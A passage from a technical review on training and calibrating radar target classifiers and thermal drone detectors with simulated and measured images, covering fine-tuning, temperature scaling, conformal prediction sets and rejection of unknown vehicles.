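Models trained separately can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98%. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) states that averaging models helps only if they make different errors. It also finds that ensembles are no more robust to changed images than a better single network would be.

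An engineer with some measured images might instead average a network trained on simulated images with one trained on measured images. Their errors would differ more, but the simulated-image network could still outweigh the other. Suppose the target is a T-72. The simulated-image network scores the T-62 higher by 3, a confidence of 0.95, while the other scores the T-72 higher by 1.5, a confidence of 0.82. The averaged scores favour the T-62 by 0.75, so the pair is wrong with a confidence of 0.68. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) also warns that averaging can work poorly when one network is more miscalibrated than the other on new images.

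### Mixing, or pretraining and fine-tuning

Flynn and colleagues mixed simulated and measured images in one training set. The main alternative is to pretrain the network on simulated images and then fine-tune it (continue training it) on measured images only. The final adjustments then depend only on measured data, even when few measured images are available. However, the network may lose what it could learn only from simulated images, such as how a vehicle looks from angles that no measured image covers.

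In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues at the engineering company KBR tested fine-tuning on radar images. They simulated ten MSTAR vehicle types at 15 degrees elevation, with one image per degree of azimuth in each of four polarisations, or 1,440 images per type. They pretrained networks on these images, fine-tuned them on random portions of the measured images taken at 17 degrees, and tested them on those taken at 15 degrees. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the measured images alone.

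Pretraining helped at every amount of measured data, and it helped most when measured data were scarce. With 10% of the measured images, it raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, to about the level reached with twice as many measured images and no pretraining. Raeker and colleagues conclude that good simulated images can replace half or more of the measured ones.

A smaller experiment used the five types that MSTAR and SAMPLE share. Training on SAMPLE's simulated images alone gave 64.4% accuracy, and training on about 45 measured MSTAR images alone, only nine per type, gave 77.2%. Pretraining on the simulated images and fine-tuning on the measured ones gave 90.6%. However, MSTAR's training and test images match closely, as Raeker and colleagues point out.

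They also found that simulation can still help when measured images are plentiful but match the test poorly. Networks trained only on SAMPLE's measured images reached about 85% on the MSTAR test. Pretraining on images simulated for that test improved this considerably, even when all the measured training images were used. Pretraining on SAMPLE's own simulated images helped only a little.

Pretraining on simulated images gives a classifier some general knowledge of radar images that carries over to measured ones. In another test, the simulated images showed five vehicle types and all the measured images showed five others. Pretraining still helped, but only slightly, so most of the larger gains must come from learning what the particular vehicles look like. That knowledge is also the most vulnerable to errors in the vehicles' 3D models.

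Raeker and colleagues tried freezing the early layers of the network so that fine-tuning changed only the later ones. This helped slightly when they fine-tuned on 5% to 10% of the measured images. With more images, fine-tuning the whole network worked better.

Vanherle, Moonen and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data*, compared mixing real images with simulated ones and fine-tuning on real images after training on simulated ones. They tested both methods on the detection of metal parts, keeping the total number of images at 3,510. The best mixture scored 80.1 out of 100, while fine-tuning scored 82.1 with only a small share of real images and 83.7 with equal numbers of real and simulated images. But the researchers retrained only the last part of the network in the initial stage of training and the whole network during fine-tuning. This difference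 could explain the advantage of fine-tuning, because in a separate test on simulated images alone, retraining the whole network instead of the last part raised the score from 71.5 to 81.3.

*Data Safety* (2026), by contrast, reports that mixing 10% real photographs into a set of generated ones greatly improved frog recognition, whereas fine-tuning for 150 passes on 10% of the real photographs hardly improved the results. An engineer should therefore try both methods and compare them on measured images held out from both.

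### When only some vehicles have measured images

Camus and colleagues object to fine-tuning because measured images of the vehicle of interest may not exist. An engineer without them could still add measured images of other vehicles, such as friendly ones. The network would learn from these how the sensor renders ground and metal, but it could also learn a false rule.

*Data Safety* tested this arrangement by replacing the generated training images of frogs with real photographs and leaving the other classes unchanged. The networks then recognised many more of the real frogs, but they also labelled many other things as frogs. They had probably learned to associate the look of a real photograph with frogs, because only the frog training images had that look.

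A target classifier could make dangerous errors if its training set has measured images of the M60 but only simulated ones of the T-72. It can learn to treat measured clutter and sensor noise as signs of an M60. It may then label measured T-72s as M60s, with high confidence because that rule never failed in training. Flynn and colleagues avoided this by including measured images of all 13 target types in the training set.

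### Drones in thermal images

Liiv and colleagues also pretrained drone detectors on their 20,000 simulated thermal images, then fine-tuned them on 100 real images chosen to be as varied as possible. They tested the detectors on the 3,000 real images from their comparison, which show three kinds of drone. With two controlled exceptions, the test recordings came from different datasets than the 100 training images, so this test is stricter than the radar ones.

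The simulated images differed more from the test set than the 100 real training images did. Their difference scores, computed from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, were 332 and 223, where zero means no difference. The real training images were also far from the test set, partly because thermal cameras differ in their gain control. For cut-outs of the drones alone, the scores were 160 for the simulated images and 85 for the real ones. The simulated drones were about as varied as the real drones, but the simulated backgrounds were over three times as varied as the real backgrounds.

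The table shows results for some of the detectors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the drones and draws more accurate boxes around them.

| Detector | 20,000 simulated images | 100 real images | Simulated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv13, smallest | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| YOLOv13, large | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| RF-DETR, smallest | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
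| RF-DETR, large | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Every detector except Faster R-CNN performed better when trained on 100 real images than on 20,000 simulated ones. Using both was best in every case, but the gain over real images alone was only 0.015 to 0.063 for the YOLOv13 and RF-DETR models. All the detectors had already trained on everyday photographs, which probably helps explain how most of them could learn from so few thermal images. Liiv and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

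Detectors trained on simulated images were better at finding drones than at drawing accurate boxes around them. On a more lenient score that accepts rough boxes, the large RF-DETR reached 0.88 with simulated images alone and 0.98 with simulated and measured images together.

Adding nearly 20,000 colour photographs of birds to the simulated images improved the scores of most detectors, even though it raised the measured distance between the image sets from 332 to 368. The smallest YOLOv13's score rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Liiv and colleagues suggest that birds resemble drones in shape, so training on them helps the detector learn finer distinctions. After fine-tuning, the bird images helped some detectors and harmed others. An engineer therefore can't rely on such a distance to predict accuracy, let alone calibration.

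These scores don't measure whether a detector's confidence is accurate. They depend on how confidence ranks the detections, so halving every confidence value would leave them unchanged. When the study combined simulated and real images, it always trained on the simulated ones first, so it never tested a single mixed training set.

### What higher accuracy does to confidence

Adding measured images changes average confidence as well as accuracy. The change in overconfidence is

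$$\Delta(\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}) = \Delta\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \Delta\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$$

so overconfidence falls only if confidence rises by less than accuracy. The table shows three invented cases, the first two with the accuracies from the SAMPLE sweep:

| Case | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence was already high | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.40 → 0.10 |
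| Confidence was moderate | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.98 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning continues for longer | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

Average confidence can't exceed 1, so average overconfidence can't exceed the share of wrong answers. In the tests by Flynn and colleagues, adding 250 measured images to the training set lowers this limit from 57 to 14 percentage points for one network and from 65 to 8 for the average of 25 networks. A classifier that was badly overconfident before must therefore become better calibrated on average, but one whose confidence was roughly right may get worse, as in the middle row. Even in the top row, 15% of answers are still wrong, and confidence in those may have gone up.

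Experiments outside radar have found cases like the one in the bottom row. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that classify images or answer multiple-choice questions. Later training or fine-tuning improved accuracy only marginally but substantially increased calibration error.

The closest parallel to pretraining on a simulator comes from chemistry. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) covers models of atoms trained first on less accurate data and then fine-tuned on more accurate data. During fine-tuning, their uncertainty estimates became better at ranking predictions by reliability but worse at predicting the size of the errors. Calibration was best near the start of fine-tuning. On one kind of unfamiliar data, calibration error with this two-stage training reached about 80 within 100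 training passes, compared with about 14 after 300 passes on the more accurate data alone. These models predict quantities, not classes, so the numbers don't transfer to target classifiers. The pattern is still a reason to monitor calibration throughout fine-tuning and not to choose the stopping point by accuracy alone.

Pretraining can also improve calibration. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that it reduced one measure of calibration error by more than half compared with training from scratch. The pretraining images were real photographs, so the network didn't learn a simulator's errors from them.

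More labelled data doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier was overconfident by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of its training data and by 6.6 points with all of it. Its expected calibration error was highest with 10% of the data and lowest with 20%, but these differences were about as large as those between runs with different random starts.

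### Memorised measured images

A network can memorise a small number of measured images, and its confidence on them then matches its accuracy almost perfectly. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 10,000 images to distinguish cars from trucks and tracked its ECE. Early on, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although the network still misclassified over 20% of the test images. As the network memorised the training images, its ECE on them approached zero, but its ECE on the test images rose until it was close to the error rate, because the network gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9.

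Networks that saw new images at every step didn't develop this problem, and their ECE on test images stayed low. An engineer can keep generating new simulated images but must reuse the same few measured ones. The network may therefore memorise the measured images while still learning general rules from the simulated ones.

Suppose the training set includes 80 measured images. After training, the network classifies all 80 correctly with an average confidence of 0.99, so its confidence appears to be only 1 percentage point off. On new measured images, it is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 0.97, which is 12 points too high. Fitting a temperature to the 80 memorised images would make this worse. Because the network classifies them all correctly, the fitted temperature would approach zero, which would push confidence on new images to 100%, 15 points above accuracy.

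Calculating calibration on simulated and measured images together can hide errors on the measured ones, even if the network hasn't memorised them. In a set of 806 images with 40 measured ones, confidence could be 50 percentage points too high on every measured image and correct on the simulated ones. The overall gap would be only 40 × 0.50 / 806, or about 2.5 points. The engineer needs to calculate calibration separately on measured images kept out of training.

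Carrell and colleagues also found that the difference in ECE between training and test images was usually no larger than the difference in error rate. If this pattern holds and the training ECE is close to zero, a network with 100% accuracy in training and 86% on measured test images would have a test ECE of at most about 0.14. They observed the pattern in experiments but didn't prove it, and their training and test images came from the same source, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the calibration error could be for a classifier trained mostly on simulated images.

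## Reserving measured images for calibration

An engineer with 250 labelled measured images can train on all of them, which usually gives the most accurate classifier, or reserve some to correct the classifier's confidence. Radar research offers little guidance on how to divide the images, and most of the evidence is mathematical or comes from civilian images, tabular data and text.

Reserving measured images for calibration probably lowers accuracy by only a few points. In the tests by Flynn and colleagues, the gain per image shrank as they added more, so the last 50 of the 250 measured images probably added well under a fifth of the total gain of 43 points. The engineer can use the reserved images to correct confidence that may be 10 or more points too high.

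### Why training images can't be used for calibration

Calibrating on memorised training images raises confidence that should be lowered, as the example with 80 measured images showed. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the widely used scikit-learn software library, warns of this bias for calibration in general. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, large networks are prone to such overconfidence because, after they classify nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising their confidence.

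As with test images, it is better to reserve whole vehicles than single views.

Using the reserved images to choose the training settings is also risky when there are few of them. Suppose an engineer trains ten networks with different settings, and each has 85% accuracy on measured images in general. With 50 reserved images, the standard error of each accuracy estimate is about 5 points, so the best of the ten could appear to reach about 93% by luck. Fitting a temperature for that network on the same images would leave the network's confidence about 8 points too high. The error is smaller if the ten networks tend to fail on the same images.

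### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets every measured image serve for both training and calibration, but never for the same network. With 250 images, it works like this:

1. Divide the images into five parts of 50, keeping all views of a vehicle in the same part.
2. Train a network on the simulated images and four of the parts, then record its raw scores on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each part has been left out once. All 250 images now have scores from a network that did not train on them.
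4. Fit one temperature to the 250 sets of scores.
5. Train a final network on all the images and use that temperature with it.

The temperature is fitted to the five earlier networks, not the final one. The final network trains on 50 more measured images, so it may be slightly more accurate. Its random starting weights can also make it more or less accurate than the others.

The alternative in scikit-learn is to keep all five networks, calibrate each on the part it was not trained on, and average their probabilities, so that each calibration is used with the network it was fitted for. According to the guide, the result should be well calibrated and slightly more accurate than a single network. However, averaging usually raises accuracy but never raises confidence, so an average of five well-calibrated networks is likely to be somewhat underconfident.

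Cross-fitting by vehicle needs at least two measured vehicles of each type. If the only measured T-72 is held out, the network may associate the look of measured images with the other types and do worse on the T-72 than the final network would.

Neither approach leaves any images for an independent test. Wang estimates that fitting a temperature takes about a twentieth of the data needed to measure ECE without assuming a particular curve. So 250 images may be enough to correct a classifier's confidence but too few to show that the correction worked.

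### What each method needs

For ten vehicle types, temperature scaling fits one number, while Platt scaling fits 20, two per type. If 50 images are reserved, five of each type, and the scores for one type perfectly separate its five images from the other 45, the best-fitting Platt curve for that type is infinitely steep. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape for each type, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, it does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 samples.

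In a language-model test, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that just 50 examples were enough for both isotonic regression and Platt scaling to reduce ECE substantially on mathematical questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the guide, because a rough correction can still help when the original confidence is badly wrong. For a target classifier, fitting a single curve to the confidence of the chosen type would also need much less data than fitting ten.

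*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) tests a network for small photographs and finds that temperature scaling was least affected by a shrinking calibration set. As the set shrank from 5,000 images, the ECE of two more complex methods roughly tripled, from about 0.01 to 0.035, while the ECE of temperature scaling rose less steeply.

A calibration method's performance depends on more than the number of values it fits. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. Matrix scaling, which fits 110 numbers for ten classes in the version tested, was barely better than temperature scaling. Structured matrix scaling fits just as many numbers but came first on average, because it penalises large corrections more strongly when data are scarce. Isotonic regression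 did poorly, but a version that joins its steps with straight lines did better.

Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by Brier score because methods that sort predictions into groups can lower ECE while making the probabilities less useful. In all their experiments, the calibration images came from the same source as the test images. An engineer with 50 measured images could try the structured variant, but temperature scaling is the safer default.

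### An example with 25, 50 and 100 reserved images

Suppose a classifier that chooses between two vehicle types was trained on both simulated and measured images. On new measured images, the margin between its two scores is always 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95, but the classifier is right only 85% of the time. The ideal temperature is 3 / ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

The engineer doesn't know the 85% and has to estimate it from the reserved images. Because the margin is always the same, the fitted temperature makes confidence equal to the share of reserved images that the classifier gets right. If it gets 20 of 25 right, for example, the corrected confidence is 0.80. The table shows how much the results depend on which images the engineer happens to reserve, assuming that they are independent:

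| Reserved images | Fitted $T$, in about 95% of cases | Corrected confidence, in about 95% of cases | Chance that calibration makes confidence worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.94 to 3.18 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 16% |
| 50 | 1.09 to 2.60 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.30 to 2.37 | 0.78 to 0.91 | under 1% |

Reserving even 25 measured images is usually better than reserving none, but the corrected confidence is still uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. Reserving 100 images instead of 50 lowers its standard error from 5.0 to 3.6 points, and the engineer must weigh that gain against the accuracy lost by training on 50 fewer images.

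If the 100 images are ten views of each of ten vehicles, with a correlation of 0.2 as in the earlier examples, they provide only about as much information as 36 independent images.

For $n$ reserved images, margin $m$ and accuracy $a$, the standard error of the temperature is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(T) \approx \frac{T^2}{m\sqrt{n\,a(1-a)}}$$

This gives 0.56, 0.40 and 0.28 for the three rows. The term $m^2 a(1-a)$ is the variance of an image's raw scores under the corrected probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro link this variance to the amount of information in a calibration set. The variance is close to zero when the classifier puts almost all the probability on one type, so even a large number of such images may provide little information about the temperature.

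Small calibration sets are a particular problem for accurate classifiers. With 25 reserved images, a classifier that is 95% accurate has a 28% chance of classifying them all correctly, and the fitted temperature then goes to zero. Wang concludes that rare errors make the temperature easier to estimate, because the scores are then more spread out. But the approximations behind that conclusion give an information of $\varepsilon\,(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})^2$ per image for an error rate $\varepsilon$, which is highest at an error rate of about 14% and falls towards zero as errors become rarer.

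### Adding simulated images to the calibration set

With so few measured images, an engineer may be tempted to add simulated ones to the calibration set. Suppose the classifier has a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 98% on simulated images, for which the ideal temperature is 1.03. Adding them to 50 measured images that match the true accuracy of 85% gives these results:

| Simulated images added | Fitted $T$ | Confidence on measured images |
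|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

When the fit uses 1,000 simulated images and 50 measured ones, it removes only about 1 of the original 10 points of overconfidence. The log loss weights every image equally, and the measured images make up less than 5% of the total.

The engineer can reduce this effect by giving each simulated image less weight. If the two sources have equal total weight, the temperature is 1.40 and confidence is about 4.5 points too high on average, but the result depends only half as much on which measured images are in the set. Equal weighting lowers the typical error in confidence from 7.1 points to 5.8 with 25 measured images, but raises it from 3.6 points to 4.9 with 100. The best weight therefore depends on how wrong the simulator is, and finding that out requires measured images. With 50 or more independent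 measured images, fitting the temperature to them alone is simpler and probably better.

### Prediction sets, step by step

The engineer can also use the reserved images to build prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with a simpler method than the running totals that Argüello Ron and colleagues used:

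1. For each reserved image, take the probability that the classifier gives to the true type and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that image.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest. For a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 images and a target of 90%, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score.
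3. For a new image, list every type with a probability of at least $1-q$.

If the 46th score is 0.85, the set includes every type with a probability of 0.15 or more. An image with probabilities of 0.62 for the T-72, 0.30 for the T-62 and 0.08 for the BMP-2 gets the set "T-72 or T-62".

If the new image comes from the same population as the 50 reserved ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when all the scores are ranked together. The set contains the true type if that score is among the first 46, which has a probability of 46/51, or 90.2%. In general, for $n$ reserved images, the probability that the set contains the true type is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no scores are tied, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

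This argument holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A poor classifier still gives valid sets, but they will be large. The engineer can fit a temperature on simulated images first and then use all the reserved images to set the threshold. A badly chosen temperature may make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee requires the reserved and new images to be drawn in the same way. Training images don't meet this condition because their scores are too low. Many views of a few vehicles don't meet it either if the classifier will be used on other vehicles. To get a guarantee for new vehicles, an engineer could reserve one randomly chosen image per vehicle, provided the vehicles are a fair sample of those the sensor will observe.

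### How far coverage can vary

Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true type. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, and the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution for independent images with no tied scores:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

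The brackets mean rounding down. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 4 percentage points with 50 calibration images and 2 points with 250. A 90% set built from 50 images could therefore easily have a true coverage of 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration images, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

A 90% coverage target requires at least nine calibration images. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the only valid set is the list of all types. With nine, the threshold is the highest score, so a single badly misclassified image can make every set very large. A 95% target requires at least 19 images, and a 99% target at least 99.

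Average coverage can also be high when the sets always miss one type. If ten types are equally common, the sets could contain the true type for every image of nine types and for none of the T-72s, and coverage would still be 90%. To guarantee 90% for each type, the engineer has to set a separate threshold per type, which takes at least nine images of each, or 90 for ten types. With nine images per type, the coverage for each type has a standard deviation of about 9 points. With 25 per type, which would take all 250 images, it is still about 5 points.

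### Thresholds from simulated images

A threshold set on simulated images does not guarantee coverage on measured ones, because a measured image's score is not equally likely to fall at any rank among the simulated scores. Suppose the classifier gives the true type a probability of at least 0.97 on 90% of simulated images but on only 70% of measured ones. A threshold set for 90% coverage on simulated images is then 0.97, so the prediction sets contain the true type for 70% of measured images. Some sets will be empty because no type reaches 0.97.

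Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, using images generated by Stable Diffusion rather than a physical simulator. They used 30 classes of everyday photographs and aimed for prediction sets that included the true class 95% of the time. Thresholds set with 1,000 generated images gave coverage below 95% for some classes. Thresholds set with 15 real photographs kept the guarantee, but only by including all 30 classes in every set, because ruling out any class at the 95% level requires at least 19 calibration images.

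The method starts with the threshold for the generated images and, where necessary, moves it into a range set by the ranked scores of the real ones. With 15 real and 1,000 generated images and the settings in the experiment, this means using the generated threshold or the highest of the 15 real scores, whichever is higher. A new real image has a 15 in 16 chance of scoring no higher than the highest of those 15, so coverage is at least about 94% on average, however bad the generated images are. Mixing the two sets of scores would not guarantee this.

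The method produced smaller prediction sets than the real photographs alone, even for the Siberian husky, which the generator rendered poorly. Bashari and colleagues also tried replacing the generated images with real photographs of other classes, and the sets were again smaller. An engineer who has many measured images of friendly vehicles but only 15 of a foreign tank could use the same approach. But those 15 would still have to come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will be used on, which they probably wouldn't if they all showed one tank in one place.

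### Tests with few labelled images

Chakravarthy and colleagues (2024) studied radar classifiers calibrated with little measured data, and also built prediction sets meant to include the true target at a chosen error rate. Only the abstract is openly available, and it doesn't include the number of images, the coverage or the set size, so we can't tell from it how many measured images to reserve or whether the sets were small enough to help an analyst.

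A civilian study does give such figures. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) used single frames from drone videos of seven kinds of event, such as floods, fires and traffic collisions, with 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. The three networks were pretrained on large photograph collections, and only their last layer was retrained. The whole procedure was repeated with 50 random splits.

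With a 90% target, the simple score gave average coverage of 89% to 91%, and its sets contained an average of 1.6 to 1.8 of the seven classes. The running-total score gave larger sets and coverage of 93% to 95%. For the simple score, coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and for one network it fell to 83% in the worst split. This variation agrees with the theory. With 261 calibration images, coverage should vary by about 1.8 points, and measuring it on only 112 test images adds about 2.8 points of chance variation.

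Pourkamali-Anaraki also tested whether fitting a temperature first makes the sets smaller. The table shows the average number of classes per set for the 90% target, before and after temperature scaling:

| Network | Fitted $T$ | Simple score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | below 1 | 1.75 → 1.70 | 2.48 → 2.30 |
| DenseNet | below 1 | 1.84 → 1.79 | 2.61 → 2.45 |
| ResNet | above 1 | 1.62 → 1.59 | 2.29 → 2.50 |

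For ResNet, which was overconfident, temperature scaling spread the probability over more classes and made the running-total sets about 9% larger. Better-calibrated confidence therefore doesn't always give smaller sets. An engineer who needs both calibrated confidence and small sets can fit the temperature for the confidence values and build the sets from whichever scores make them smaller, as long as they choose the scores using different images from those that set the threshold.

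These results come from favourable conditions, because the random splits gave calibration and test images from the same distribution. A target classifier calibrated on vehicles at one test range and used at another would not have that advantage, even if all the images were measured.

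## Vehicles that were never simulated

A calibration set normally contains only vehicle types that the classifier was trained to recognize, but a sensor in the field also records other types, called confusers. Given a confuser, the classifier still divides its full probability among the known types, so any type it outputs is wrong. Radar studies have tested how well classifiers reject confusers, in some cases after training on simulated images alone, but they have seldom measured how confusers affect confidence. Much of the evidence on why rejection fails comes from civilian photographs.

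### How 90% becomes 72%

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on measured images of its ten types, so it is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9. If one in five images at that confidence shows a confuser, it is right on only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. No calibration test on the ten types can reveal this drop, because the classifier's ECE on those types would be the same whether it gave every confuser a confidence of 0.2 or 0.99.

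The share of confusers at a given confidence, $u$, depends on how common they are and how often they get that confidence. Let $\pi$ be the share of all images that show confusers, and let $q_{\mathrm{known}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{conf}}$ be the shares of known vehicles and confusers that get a confidence of about 0.9. Then

$$u = \frac{\pi\,q_{\mathrm{conf}}}{\pi\,q_{\mathrm{conf}} + (1-\pi)\,q_{\mathrm{known}}}$$

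If 40% of known vehicles and 10% of confusers get this confidence, the results at three sites are:

| Confusers among all images | Confusers among images at 0.9 | Right at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 88% |
| 50% | 20% | 72% |
| 90% | 69% | 28% |

The classifier and its calibration are the same in every row. An engineer could lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.72 to suit the middle site, but 0.72 would still be far too high on a road full of civilian trucks. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) includes the expected share of unknowns in its probability model, but someone still has to supply that share. Prediction sets have the same weakness. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary ones can lose coverage by up to the probability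 of a new class.

### Why low confidence doesn't mark a confuser

Rejecting images with low confidence may not exclude vehicles that were never simulated. Low confidence means that the classifier can't clearly distinguish between known types, but an unsimulated vehicle may closely resemble just one of them. For example, a classifier may give similar scores to T-72 and T-62 for a blurred image of a T-72, yet confidently label an unsimulated tank with a similar turret as a T-72. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on known classes to recognise new ones.

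Measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. A common distance measure reached an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The vehicles most similar to the targets are therefore likely to be the hardest to reject. Chen, Xiao and Fang describe the same failure in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), in tests that include photographs of birds and aircraft.

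An engineer can also train the classifier on examples of things it should reject. Inkawhich (2023) tested this on radar in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR's vehicles. A small classifier then used these features to learn seven MSTAR types from 1 to 25 labelled measured images of each. In one version, called outlier exposure, the classifier also learned to give all seven types equal probability when shown the unlabelled images. The remaining three MSTAR types, which changed from run to run, served as confusers.

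The table shows the AUROC without and with outlier exposure:

| Images to reject | 1 labelled image per type | 25 labelled images per type |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measured vehicles | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.60 → 0.93 | 0.68 → 0.97 |
| Random noise | 0.42 → 0.99 | 0.21 → over 0.99 |

Without outlier exposure, the classifier trained on 25 images per type was more confident on random noise than on a known vehicle 79% of the time. Outlier exposure fixed this almost completely but hardly helped with held-out vehicles. More labelled images helped much more with those. The classifier probably learned little from the ship images used for outlier exposure about the details that distinguish one land vehicle from another.

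These AUROC values also don't show that confidence was calibrated. The detection score was the confidence at a temperature of 100, a value chosen on validation data. With seven types and raw scores within 10 points of each other, that temperature keeps every confidence below 0.16. The score can still rank images by familiarity, but it is useless as a probability.

The middle row of the table matters most for simulated training. The classifier in that row was trained on measured vehicles, and it rejected simulated vehicles more easily than measured vehicles of types absent from its training data. The simulated vehicles also stood on different ground, so their rendering may not be the only cause. Still, an unfamiliar image appearance can evidently be easier to detect than an unfamiliar vehicle type. The same difference in appearance arises when a classifier trained on simulated images is used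 on measured ones.

### An unfamiliar sensor or an unfamiliar vehicle

A measured image of a known vehicle already differs from the simulated images a classifier was trained on. In an invented example, a detector gives every image a familiarity score. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 10 for simulated images of known vehicles, 8 for measured images of known vehicles and 6.8 for measured images of confusers. The AUROC for separating known vehicles from confusers in measured images is 0.80, about what Flynn and colleagues found without measured training images.

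The two measured distributions overlap, so every threshold makes mistakes. The last column assumes equal numbers of known vehicles and confusers, and a classifier that correctly names 90% of the known vehicles it accepts:

| How the engineer sets the threshold | Threshold | Known vehicles rejected | Confusers accepted | Accepted vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To accept 95% of simulated known vehicles | 8.36 | 64% | 6% | 77% |
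| Midway between the two measured averages | 7.40 | 27% | 27% | 65% |
| To accept 95% of measured known vehicles | 6.36 | 5% | 67% | 53% |

A threshold set on simulated images to reject 5% of the known targets rejects 64% of them in measured images. Loosening it enough to accept 95% of the known targets in measured images also lets in two thirds of the confusers.

Simulating some confusers as well doesn't correct the threshold. If their scores average 8.8, the midpoint between the simulated averages is 9.4, and a threshold there would reject 92% of the measured known vehicles. The AUROC on simulated images is also 0.80 in this case, so the detector appears to work equally well on measured images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when all the measured scores shift together.

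Rainey and colleagues observed such a shift on SAMPLE. Their outlier test rejected every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. But with its threshold set to reject 1% of the noisy simulated images, it also rejected 16% to 32% of the measured images. If the distances followed bell curves, these rates would correspond to a shift of 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations, close to the 2 in the example.

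Across the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, about two thirds of the rejected measured images had been classified correctly. Rejection still raised accuracy on the remaining images, from 69% to 76% for the weakest network and from 87% to 92% for the strongest. The study included no other vehicle types, so its results don't show how many confusers a looser threshold would accept.

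Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject unfamiliar images of known classes. Some think it should reject only new classes and the classifier should handle everything else. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for rejecting unfamiliar images of known classes too, because some changes make a prediction unreliable even when the class is known. Results from the test by Rainey and colleagues support both positions. The detector rejected 82% to 96% of the measured images taken at a high elevation, about 30 degrees. One network had classified only 26% of these images correctly, so rejecting them was sensible. The network with the most rejections had classified 81% correctly, so most of the rejected predictions were correct.

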